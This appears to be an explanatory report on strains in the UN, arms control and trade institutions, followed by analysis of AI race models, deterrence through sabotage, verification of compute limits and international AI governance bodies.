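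The current talks on reforming the UN Security Council began 17 years ago. In July 2026 the General Assembly again carried them over to its next session, according to IANS's *India decries UNSC reform held hostage by small group* (2026). India, Brazil, Germany and Japan want permanent seats, and India insists that new permanent members must have the veto for as long as the veto exists. Pakistan and Italy lead a group that opposes any new permanent seats for individual countries. Pakistan wants to abolish or severely restrict the veto, according to Geo News' *'Institutional paralysis': Pakistan urges abolition or curbs on UNSC veto power* (2026).

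China says Security Council reform should put Africa first. But it opposes deadlines and negotiations over a written text until states agree on the whole package, according to Global Times' *UN Security Council reform should address over-representation of developed countries* (2026). States will find it hard to agree on a package without a text to negotiate over. The delay suits China, because its rivals India and Japan are both candidates for permanent seats, and it does not hurt the other permanent members.

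If each permanent member independently blocked 5 per cent of drafts, 77 per cent would escape a veto with the current five members. India's extra vetoes would lower that share to 57 per cent, assuming the four candidates and two African states joined to make 11 permanent members. The real drop would probably be smaller because some members, such as China and Russia, often veto the same drafts.

### Who isn't paying?

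At the end of September 2026 the United States owed the UN $4.26 billion, according to a report by Congress's research service summarised in Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026). It owed $2.95 billion of this for peacekeeping and $1.31 billion for the regular budget, which pays for most of the UN's other core work. The $1.31 billion was about 90 per cent of all unpaid regular dues. Meanwhile, Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026) reports that 141 countries had paid their regular dues in full, up from 136 a year earlier. So most governments still pay, although China often pays late and owed $697 million for peacekeeping in November 2025.

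US arrears to the UN come partly from a 1994 decision by Congress to cap the US share of peacekeeping costs at 25 per cent. The UN charges the US 26.15 per cent, but on the current peacekeeping budget of $5.1 billion, that gap adds only about $60 million a year. US peacekeeping arrears grew by $580 million between mid-November 2025 and the end of September 2026. Some of this growth may reflect the timing of bills, but most of it must come from the administration's decision to delay or withhold payments.

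The UN has cut its spending in response. The regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, about 7 per cent less than in 2025, and the UN abolished some 2,900 posts in January, according to *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026). The peacekeeping budget fell by 10 per cent, and in October 2025 Guterres announced plans to send home a quarter of uniformed peacekeepers. The peacekeeping cuts may prove the most damaging, because there is better evidence that peacekeeping reduces violence than there is for any other UN activity.

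Early in 2026 Guterres warned of the UN's "imminent financial collapse", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*. The collapse has not come so far, and in September the United States paid $725 million towards the regular budget, nearly a full year's dues. A state loses its vote in the General Assembly once it owes two years of contributions, which for the United States would be about $4.4 billion, by a rough calculation from recent budgets. The United States owes not far below that amount, though it would keep its Security Council veto even if it lost its General Assembly vote.

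### What has the United States left, and why?

No country has left the UN itself, but in February 2025 Trump ordered the United States out of the UN Human Rights Council and began a review of all the international organisations it supported. In January 2026 he ordered withdrawal from 66 of them, 31 of which were linked to the UN, including the main climate treaty. The United States also left the World Health Organization (WHO) that month. Some of the 66 are UN offices that have no members, so leaving them means ending American funding and participation.

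Withdrawals can be temporary. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, in 1984 and returned in 2003, then left in 2018 and returned in 2023. In 2025 it announced a third departure.

The administration argues that many of these bodies waste money, duplicate one another or promote policies that Americans never chose. At a UN vote on violence against women in November 2026, American diplomats said that each country had the sovereign right to set its own abortion laws without UN interference, according to Mint's *Why the US abstained from the UN resolution on violence against women*. In March they had objected to "censorship language" on AI in another UN text. The administration wants the UN to go "back to basics" by doing less and concentrating on peace and security.

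The United States thinks the UN keeps missions going long after they have stopped being useful. The mission in Western Sahara was supposed to help prepare a referendum, which never took place. In November the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, told the General Assembly that former UN leaders and envoys had concluded that the original plan was unworkable, according to Le Site Info's *Sahara marocain* (2026). The United States also pushed to close the mission in Lebanon because it had failed to confront the armed group Hezbollah.

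The complaint about Western Sahara is fair, because the planned vote has still not been held after 35 years. The complaint about Lebanon is weaker, because governments did not give peacekeepers there the troops or the mandate to fight a war with Hezbollah. The administration rejects the climate treaty's purpose, so waste cannot explain the decision to leave it. A country that thinks a mission has failed can vote to end it, rather than vote for it and then not pay.

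Much of the damage to the UN's finances and membership has come from the United States, the strongest state, rather than from rising powers. China's assessed share of the regular budget is now 20 per cent, close to America's 22. The source of the damage fits poorly with the idea that multipolarity by itself weakens institutions, and better with the realist view that institutions depend on whether powerful states still find them useful.

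### Is the Board of Peace a rival to the Security Council?

The Board began as part of Trump's plan to end the war in Gaza. In November 2025 the Council adopted an American resolution that welcomed the Board as a transitional administration for Gaza and authorised it to set up a temporary military force there. China and Russia abstained.

The Board's charter, which Trump and representatives of about 20 countries signed in January 2026, describes an organisation that promotes peace wherever conflict threatens it, and does not mention Gaza. Trump is the chairman, with no fixed term. He chooses which states to invite, and the members' decisions need his approval. Members serve for three years, but this limit does not apply to those that contribute more than $1 billion in the first year.

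One man can block the Board's decisions, a power that five governments each have in the Council. That may make the Board faster, but it gives China and Russia little reason to accept its decisions. The Board also depends on the Council for its legal authority in Gaza and is supposed to report to it. Elsewhere, the Board would have only the powers that its members and the countries concerned agreed to give it. It would become a rival to the Council if it took on other wars without asking the Council first.

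It may already be taking some work away from the Security Council, which held seven meetings on the Middle East and the Palestinian question in the first half of 2026, compared with 22 a year earlier. Security Council Report thinks the ceasefire plan may explain the drop, which seems at least as likely as a shift of work away from the Council.

### Do states still obey the rules?

In May 2026 Guterres told the Council that states were challenging or ignoring basic rules, including the ban on using force against one another. According to Mishra, he added that the world had more conflicts than at any time since the UN's founding. But most of these are civil wars, which the ban does not cover, so their number is weak evidence of whether states obey the Charter.

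Orders from the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, are a clearer test of institutional strength. In March 2022 the court ordered Russia to suspend its invasion of Ukraine, but Russia continued. In May 2024 it ordered Israel to halt its offensive in the Gazan city of Rafah. Israel denied that the order required a complete halt and continued the offensive. In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran without the UN Security Council's authorisation.

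Major powers have rejected international rulings before. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua. The United States rejected the ruling and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. China also rejected a 2016 arbitration ruling against its claims in the South China Sea. Russia's annexation of four Ukrainian regions in 2022 is a sharper break with the past, because conquest on this scale had become rare after 1945.

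Other states have a better record. The legal scholar Aloysius Llamzon found in 2007 that states had substantially complied with almost all of the court's final judgments. Nigeria, for example, handed the oil-rich Bakassi peninsula to Cameroon after losing a case in 2002. No one publishes an agreed yearly measure, so it is hard to say how much compliance has worsened.

### What is left of nuclear arms control?

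New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and up to 18 inspections of the other's sites a year. The inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe them for another year if the United States did the same, but the two governments signed no agreement to do so before the treaty expired.

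The inspections may be a greater loss than the limits. Satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot easily show how many warheads each missile carries, which inspectors can check on the ground. Without inspections, each side would take longer to notice cheating.

The United States wants the next nuclear arms agreement to include China. China refuses because its arsenal is much smaller. It had about 600 warheads in 2025, while the United States and Russia each had several thousand. A three-way deal would also face the problem that at most one country can have an arsenal that matches the other two combined.

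New START was a bilateral treaty, but some multilateral weapons agreements are losing members. Between December 2025 and February 2026, five countries that normally support international law (Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania) left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because they feared Russia. Their withdrawal is a clear case of the security dilemma. However, nearly every state still belongs to the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency still has inspectors, though Iran has often restricted their work.

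### Is world trade splitting into blocs?

The World Trade Organization (WTO) used to have something close to a supreme court for trade, called the Appellate Body. After a panel ruled on a dispute, the losing side could appeal to it. An appeal needs three judges. The United States blocked new appointments, complaining that the judges missed their deadlines and invented obligations governments had never accepted. In December 2019 the number of judges fell below three, and there have been none since late 2020. A government that loses can now stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing, because the Appellate Body cannot hear the case.

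Most trade still follows WTO rules. The WTO estimated in 2025 that about 72 per cent of world goods trade took place on its basic terms, under which a country offers the same tariff to all members. The share had been about 80 per cent before that year's American tariffs.

Economists at the IMF and the WTO have studied whether trade is splitting along political lines. They sort countries into blocs, partly by how they vote at the UN, and use a *gravity model*, which predicts trade between two countries from things such as the size of their economies and the distance between them. Gita Gopinath and colleagues at the IMF (2024) found that after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, trade between an American-leaning and a Chinese-leaning bloc fell by about 12 per cent, and foreign investment by about 20 per cent, relative to trade and investment within blocs.

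If trade within blocs grows from 100 to 110 while trade between them slips from 100 to 97, trade between blocs has fallen 12 per cent relative to trade within them, but only 3 per cent in absolute terms. The Great Fracture that Guterres fears would be much worse than this. Gopinath and colleagues also found that non-aligned "connector" countries were becoming more important as links between the blocs. For example, a Chinese company that ships parts to Vietnam for assembly and sale in America may appear to have left the American market, although its goods still reach America by a longer route.

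Estimates of the cost of a full split in the world economy vary widely. IMF staff suggested in 2023 that trade fragmentation could cost between 0.2 and 7 per cent of world output, and that some countries could lose 8 to 12 per cent if technology split as well. The WTO estimated in 2025 that a split into two blocs would eventually lower world output by nearly 7 per cent. These estimates assume that barriers rise by a given amount, without predicting that they will. The results depend heavily on how easily companies can find other suppliers.

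### Are institutions declining or changing form?

States still make universal agreements. A treaty to protect marine life on the high seas came into force in January 2026 after more than 60 countries ratified it. In May 2025 WHO members adopted an agreement on preparing for pandemics by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions and the United States absent. They put off the hardest part, how to share samples of dangerous germs and the vaccines made from them. A WTO agreement to limit harmful fishing subsidies took effect in September 2025, and the United States, China and the European Union had all accepted it.

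Technical agencies also continue to do little-noticed work, such as setting aviation standards and allocating radio frequencies, but great powers can still put pressure on them. In October 2025, members of the UN's shipping agency were about to adopt a charge on ships' carbon emissions. The United States threatened supporters with tariffs and visa restrictions, and members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

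Trade appeals and sanctions monitoring have partly changed form rather than simply declined, because smaller groups of countries now do some of the work. The European Union, China and several dozen other WTO members have agreed to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators, though the United States has not joined. After Russia ended the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, 11 countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team. The team can publish evidence, but Russia and China can dismiss it more easily than evidence from a panel they had helped to create.

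New groupings are growing too. BRICS has admitted Indonesia and several Middle Eastern and African countries since 2024, and in 2025 China and more than 30 other states founded an organisation in Hong Kong to mediate disputes. But having more members does not necessarily make such groups more capable. BRICS, for example, includes both Iran and the United Arab Emirates, which Iran attacked in 2026.

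Nuclear inspections have declined. Like-minded countries can hear appeals in their own trade disputes without the United States, but nobody can inspect Russian missile bases without Russia's consent.

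## What does advanced AI change?

Advanced AI adds two dangers to those of earlier arms races. A developer that skimps on safety could cause a disaster that harms every country, including its own. And because AI increasingly helps build better AI, power could shift between states within months, whereas China's economic rise has taken more than forty years. Most research on what this means for rivals uses simple mathematical models, because no such race has finished yet.

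### Why might a race make AI more dangerous?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and µ, and each team chooses its caution, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Caution slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its caution, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's caution is s, its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

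A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between the teams. If e is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its caution by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team can expect to gain εse/µ. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n, so the cost is ε/n. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost, which gives:

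s = µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

When µ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a caution of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance rises to 80 per cent. A team in a larger field gains just as much from cutting corners, but it is less likely to win, so it worries less about the risk from its own AI.

If every team knows how skilled the others are, the most skilled team still wins, but it has to be reckless enough to discourage the runner-up. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ in skill and has a caution of s. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to lower its caution to s − Δ, for an expected payoff of s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The leader's caution can therefore be no higher than Δ/e. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, that leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster.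 Adding teams raises the risk because the leader is more likely to have a close rival.

The formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1:

| What teams know | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 2 | Five teams, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about anyone's skill | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own skill | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

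Adding teams can lower the risk, however, when teams know only their own skill and skill matters far more than caution. If µ is 10, the risk is 1.3 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five. Only unskilled teams take risks here, and they rarely win when there are many teams.

These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that each unit of caution reduces a team's speed by one unit, that the team with the best score always wins, and that each team chooses its level of caution only once. Later researchers have mostly changed the last two assumptions.

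### Does it help to know how far ahead a rival is?

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model. Two states compete, and the better one is only more likely to win. How much more likely depends on the race's *decisiveness*, m. If the states' scores after subtracting caution are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability:

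e^(mk₁) ÷ (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, not enmity. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning if m is 1 and 88 per cent if m is 10. When small leads nearly decide the race, knowing each other's skill raises the risk, as it can in the original model. When luck matters more, the risk is lower if states know each other's skill than if they know only their own, because states that find they are far apart in skill compete less.

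Their main historical example is the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. In 1961, the United States learned that the Soviet Union had four long-range missiles, compared with its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues think public knowledge would have made this race less dangerous. The example fits their model loosely, since the Americans responded mainly by building more missiles, not by testing them less carefully.

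*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two rival companies that develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Each can watch the other and change speed at any time. If AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster may end both companies' profits. Both race when the risk is low, but when it is high, a company in the lead stops to let safety research catch up, even without government enforcement. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

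Suppose racing makes each company's profits grow by 20 per cent a year, while keeping pace with safety research allows only 10 per cent. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, both companies are better off slowing down together once that risk exceeds 10 per cent a year. This restraint is harder to sustain when companies hide their capabilities, because one can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Knowing about rivals helps because each company can respond to what it learns.

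This model is closer to real AI development, which takes years and leaves time to respond. The original model may better fit the end of a race, when a small lead could decide the outcome. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also supports the idea that more competitors make a race worse. In its model, each added company makes the others race harder, and if one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way. Three companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that beats top scientists in every field if they race, and 69 months under a common rule on how much computing power goes into research. Gan assumes a 75 per cent chance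 of catastrophe at full speed, so the direction of these results is more informative than their size.

### Could a sudden lead start a war?

A lead in AI is more dangerous the faster it can grow. In November 2026 the evaluator METR reported that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long they take skilled people, was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the length grows tenfold in a year, and a country six months behind can handle tasks only about a third as long. The same month, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. A government could reasonably fear that a gap of a few months will soon matter a great deal, even though better software does not turn directly into military power.

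This fear makes the commitment problem worse, because nobody could hold a state to its promises once it had superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything). As in the earlier bargaining example, the longer the weaker state expects to face bad bargains, the more reason it has to fight. A lead that nobody can reverse is therefore more dangerous than an equally large one that rivals expect to close.

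Even so, the destruction a nuclear war would cause should normally deter an attack. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Fearon argues that AI will not end the nuclear powers' vulnerability to one another. To disarm a rival safely, a state would have to destroy nearly all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once, with a plan it could never fully test, while the rival used decoys and moved its weapons. Fearon is more worried that AI will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction.

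His argument is persuasive, but leaders have to believe it. Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organisation, points out in the same collection that a government may attack because it *thinks* its rival will soon be able to launch a disarming strike, even if the rival is far from having that ability. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out what makes such attacks more or less likely. According to a summary in RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty could make leaders fear the worst and strike, or make them unwilling to risk a war over a danger they cannot measure.

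Sarah Kreps thinks this uncertain period is the main danger, so a faster and more open race could be safer because it would end sooner. Miles Brundage disagrees, because speed leads developers to cut corners. The faster progress of 2026 may shorten the uncertain period, but it also leaves governments less time to check what their rivals are doing. A race with this much at stake is also unlikely to be open.

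### Would threats of sabotage keep the peace?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want to use states' fear of a rival taking the lead in AI to deter any state from trying. Under their system, *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), a state that bids for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals could start with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks or, in the worst case, strikes on data centres. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked.

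In the bargaining model, sabotage gives the weaker state a less damaging way than war to stop a shift in power. If the stronger state expects the sabotage to succeed, the project is not worth starting. The proposal also includes measures to limit escalation, such as talks between rivals, inspections, and building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Data centres are already military targets. Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, though not to stop anyone from developing superintelligence.

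AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that states cannot observe each other's progress well enough. They can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm leaves no such trace. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that cost much less to develop than its American rivals. A state may miss such a breakthrough and act too late, or mistake an ordinary cloud computing project for a rush to build superintelligence and start an unnecessary war.

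False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose a rival starts a dash in one month out of 100, and analysts detect 90 per cent of dashes but raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other months. In every 100 months, they would expect 0.9 true alarms and almost five false ones, so about 85 per cent of alarms would be false. Under MAIM, states must act first, whereas under mutual assured destruction they need only retaliate after a nuclear attack, which is much harder to mistake for something harmless.

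Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also doubts the plan. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would let a rival build an unbeatable lead, so states will probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. They are probably right that states will make such threats, but the resulting situation would not necessarily be stable, and the measures meant to stabilise it depend on much of the same inspection that an agreement to slow down would need.

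Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) focuses on resilience. If a country's AI industry could keep working after an attack, its rivals would gain less by attacking. Missile submarines helped to stabilise the nuclear rivalry in a similar way, because neither side could hope to destroy them all. However, spreading data centres over more sites to protect them would also make them harder to inspect.

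### What would an agreement have to verify?

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a strict agreement under which governments would ban training runs above a certain amount of computing power and move all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would also track new chips from the factory and restrict research that makes powerful AI cheaper to train. Each government would have to show its rivals that it was complying.

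| What to check | What inspectors could do now, with access | What they could not do reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Track new ones, because a few factories make nearly all the best | Find chips that smugglers or governments have hidden |
| Data centres | Monitor the large ones, which hold most AI computing power | Rule out chips at secret military sites |
| Training runs | Inspect all the work on a cluster, or confirm that its power is off | Recognise banned training without seeing other secrets |
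| Model use | Watch what large clusters run | Find a copied model running on a few chips |
| Research | Interview leading researchers | Detect secret programmes, or AI systems that do the research |

Training an AI model is much easier to control than its use. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government that deleted a dangerous model could not prove that it had kept no copy. Barnett therefore thinks an agreement has to stop such models from being trained.

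Even a limit on training becomes less effective over time, because the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling. Estimates of the rate range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today, 1,000 would be enough in a little over four years at the slower rate and in about 13 months at the faster one. Inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters unless governments also restricted research. Limits on research are probably the hardest to verify, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that studies of how to verify them could help people evade them.

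Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, say that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear weapons need special facilities that inspectors can recognise, while the same AI chips and models can serve a hospital or an army. To tell which, inspectors would have to look into a country's military and commercial secrets. A country would therefore have to let a rival see these secrets, as well as trust that rival to disarm.

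Catching a cheater also helps only if its rival still has time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. About 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. Without that source, the follower would need 12 months to catch up once the leader stops. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and a secret project could use them. After two years of the pause, the follower would need only 5.74 months to catch up.

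Countries need more monitoring when they have less time to respond. In Gan's example, monitoring starts to cost more than cooperation is worth 18.9 months into the pause, when the follower could catch up in less than 6.89 months. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this point to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement fail from the start. The five-year pause the AI Futures Project has proposed would need much cheaper monitoring or some other change in the terms.

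The real timeline could be longer. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, but the research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was doubling about every nine months. Governments could extend the timeline further by limiting new chips as well as training. But the model includes only the money spent on monitoring, not the secrets inspectors might learn, which could matter more to both governments.

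### Are two technological blocs forming?

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, but it has not been consistent. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China its H200, a chip far better than those the rules had allowed, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

In October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne, the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public, and the commerce ministry says most AI technology can still be exported freely. So foreigners could still use many Chinese models but might find it harder to get the technology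 to run or build models themselves.

Chip controls could make a pause easier to enforce. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. But controls that keep China behind also give it more reason to fear a permanent American lead. *Safety Not Guaranteed* examines when states use a risky technology before learning to make it safe. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary, it finds that a wider gap between rivals lowers the risk when they are not very hostile and raises it when they are.

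*The IAEA Solution* suggests nearly the opposite of chip controls. The laggard gives up one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries with it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty includes a similar bargain. Whether such a deal can last without outside enforcement depends partly on how far apart the leader and the laggard are. It would be hard to offer China such a deal while denying it the chips it most wants.

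Researchers were drifting apart before any of these controls. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, studied almost two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021, and another 1.2 million that cite them. They counted how often researchers in each pair of countries wrote papers together or cited one another, then compared these counts with randomised networks that kept each country's overall activity roughly the same.

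The comparison matters because large countries appear in more partnerships. In 2021 researchers in France wrote 198 papers with colleagues in Italy and only 52 with colleagues in Tunisia. But those 52 papers made up almost 15 per cent of Tunisia's international collaborations, while the 198 made up about 5 per cent of Italy's.

Chinese and American researchers work together and cite each other more than in 2000, but less than expected from the growth of the two countries' research, and this shortfall has grown. From 2017 to 2021, the United States had unusually strong research ties with 46 countries and China with 17. Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China. India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan moved closer to China and away from the United States, although India still worked with the United States more than expected by chance.

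France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both, so research has not split into two completely separate camps. The list also shows that research ties are a poor guide to political loyalty, since Taiwan and South Korea depend on American protection. The data on AI papers end before the chip controls began, so the controls did not cause this divergence, though they may have added to it since. The data also leave out work that companies keep secret, where the rivalry probably matters most.

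Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, expects governments to compete over military AI while companies and engineers continue to cooperate on technical standards. Max compares this to the gas trade between Russia and the European Union, which continued for years while political relations worsened. That trade did not prevent Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so technical cooperation on AI may also continue without doing much to reduce the rivalry between governments.

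### Would a deal between two countries be enough?

Only the United States and China build the strongest models, so they might be able to slow the race without a universal institution. In the original race model, cutting the field from five teams to two lowers the risk from 80 to 50 per cent even without an agreement. Two governments also have only one relationship to manage, and each would know who had broken an agreement.

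Self-interest might be enough to get states to agree to a pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can race or pause, and examines how harmful losing control of AI must be to make a pause worthwhile. Suppose a state values winning at 100, a joint pause at 50 and losing at 0. The chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if one state races and 30 per cent if both do. If the rival pauses, racing is worth 80 minus a fifth of the harm from a catastrophe, so it is better than pausing only if that harm is below 150 on the same scale. If the rival races, joining the race gives each state an even chance of winning, and is better than pausing if the harm is below 350.

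When the loss from a catastrophe is between 150 and 350, each state therefore wants to do whatever the other does. They could end up in a race that neither wants, because neither expects the other to stop. An agreement might need little enforcement in this range, but each state would have to be able to verify that the other had paused. If a government thinks the loss would be less than 150, it will race whatever its rival does, so reassurance will not help. Much of the disagreement about AI treaties is about how likely and how bad a catastrophe would be.

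A bargain between two states also leaves out everyone else. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two players but notes that companies and smaller states may be players too. The two governments would need the cooperation of Taiwan and the Netherlands to control the chip supply. Barnett thinks they could use economic pressure or threats to deal with a few countries that refused to take part, but not if those countries had a lot of untracked hardware.

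More countries would also matter as a pause went on. If the computing power needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, it would be 243 times lower after five years. Many governments and companies could then build what only the two leaders can build today. A bilateral deal might therefore be a good start, but it would have to include more countries over time or stop most of the research that reduces the computing power needed for training.

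Some people would rather have several AI powers than one. Hendrycks and colleagues call their plan a "Multipolar Strategy" and reject the idea that one state should build superintelligence first and impose its will on the rest. A monopoly would end the race, but other countries would have to trust the winner indefinitely, and they might fight to prevent the monopoly. Having several AI powers could also give smaller countries a choice of supplier.

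Having fewer developers probably makes an accident less likely, but it also makes it easier for one of them to dominate. If two powers can keep up with each other, neither has a monopoly, though they could still divide the world between them. A third power would make that harder, but a pause in AI development would then have to satisfy three pairs of rivals instead of one.

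## How far have states coordinated on AI?

By the end of 2026 most governments had taken part in some international discussion of AI, but no international agreement limited how a company could build or release a frontier model. Scholars call this arrangement a *regime complex*, a set of overlapping institutions that govern one subject with none in charge of the others. Bodies that include both the United States and China have produced only voluntary texts on AI, and no binding text includes both countries.

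| Body | Who belongs | What it can decide | What it has produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 individual experts | What the evidence shows | A preliminary report and a first thematic brief |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | Nothing binding | One meeting, in July 2026 |
| AI summits | Countries and companies the host invites | Voluntary declarations | Four summits since 2023, with pledges from companies |
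| Network of AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | How to test models together | Joint tests and shared methods |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it | Duties for governments | A treaty |
| WAICO | 37 countries | Not yet settled | A founding agreement |

### What can the UN bodies do?

In 2024 a UN advisory body checked which states had joined the seven most important AI initiatives. Only the members of the G7, a group of rich democracies, had joined all seven, and at least a hundred states had joined none (Chesterman 2026, *Architecture Without an Architect?*). Chesterman, a legal scholar in Singapore who was the body's principal researcher, says that when governments discussed the matter at the UN that September, they had no desire for an ambitious new institution and little money to fund one.

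The UN General Assembly created two modest bodies in August 2025. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, assesses evidence about risks and benefits, but it cannot tell states what to do, and its mandate excludes military AI. The United States called the panel an overreach by the UN. When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

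The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva in July 2026. According to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026), the panel presented its preliminary report there, which included evidence of human rights violations and damage to democratic institutions. In September the panel published its first brief on a single theme. El Balad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that Guterres invited outside experts, including those at frontier AI companies, to contribute to the panel's work.

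Institutionalists would expect such a panel to help, because governments that agree on the facts have less to argue about. But the panel provides general knowledge about AI and does not monitor compliance. Its members have no right to enter a laboratory and check whether a government is keeping its promises.

### What became of the AI summits?

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States, China and India, signed a declaration that warned of possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep those risks below limits they would set themselves.

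The third summit, in Paris in February 2025, replaced "safety" in its title with "action". The United States and Britain refused to sign its declaration, while China, India and about 60 others signed. Chesterman says many attendees thought the summit was more of a trade show than a forum on managing AI. India held the fourth summit in February 2026 and focused it on spreading the benefits of AI. 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration.

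The number of signatories roughly tripled in just over two years, but the later texts contained less about catastrophic risk. A government loses little by endorsing wider access to AI, so the longer list of signatories is weak evidence of closer coordination.

The summits' most useful product is probably the network of national AI institutes, which are government bodies that test models and study their risks. Britain and the United States set up the first two at the time of the Bletchley summit, and the network began work in November 2024. Its members have run joint tests of, for example, whether a model behaves differently in different languages. They rely mostly on companies' cooperation for access to unreleased models. Britain and the United States have since removed "safety" from their institutes' names. China does not belong to the network, so Chinese and American experts cannot use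 it to check each other's results.

### Is there a treaty on AI?

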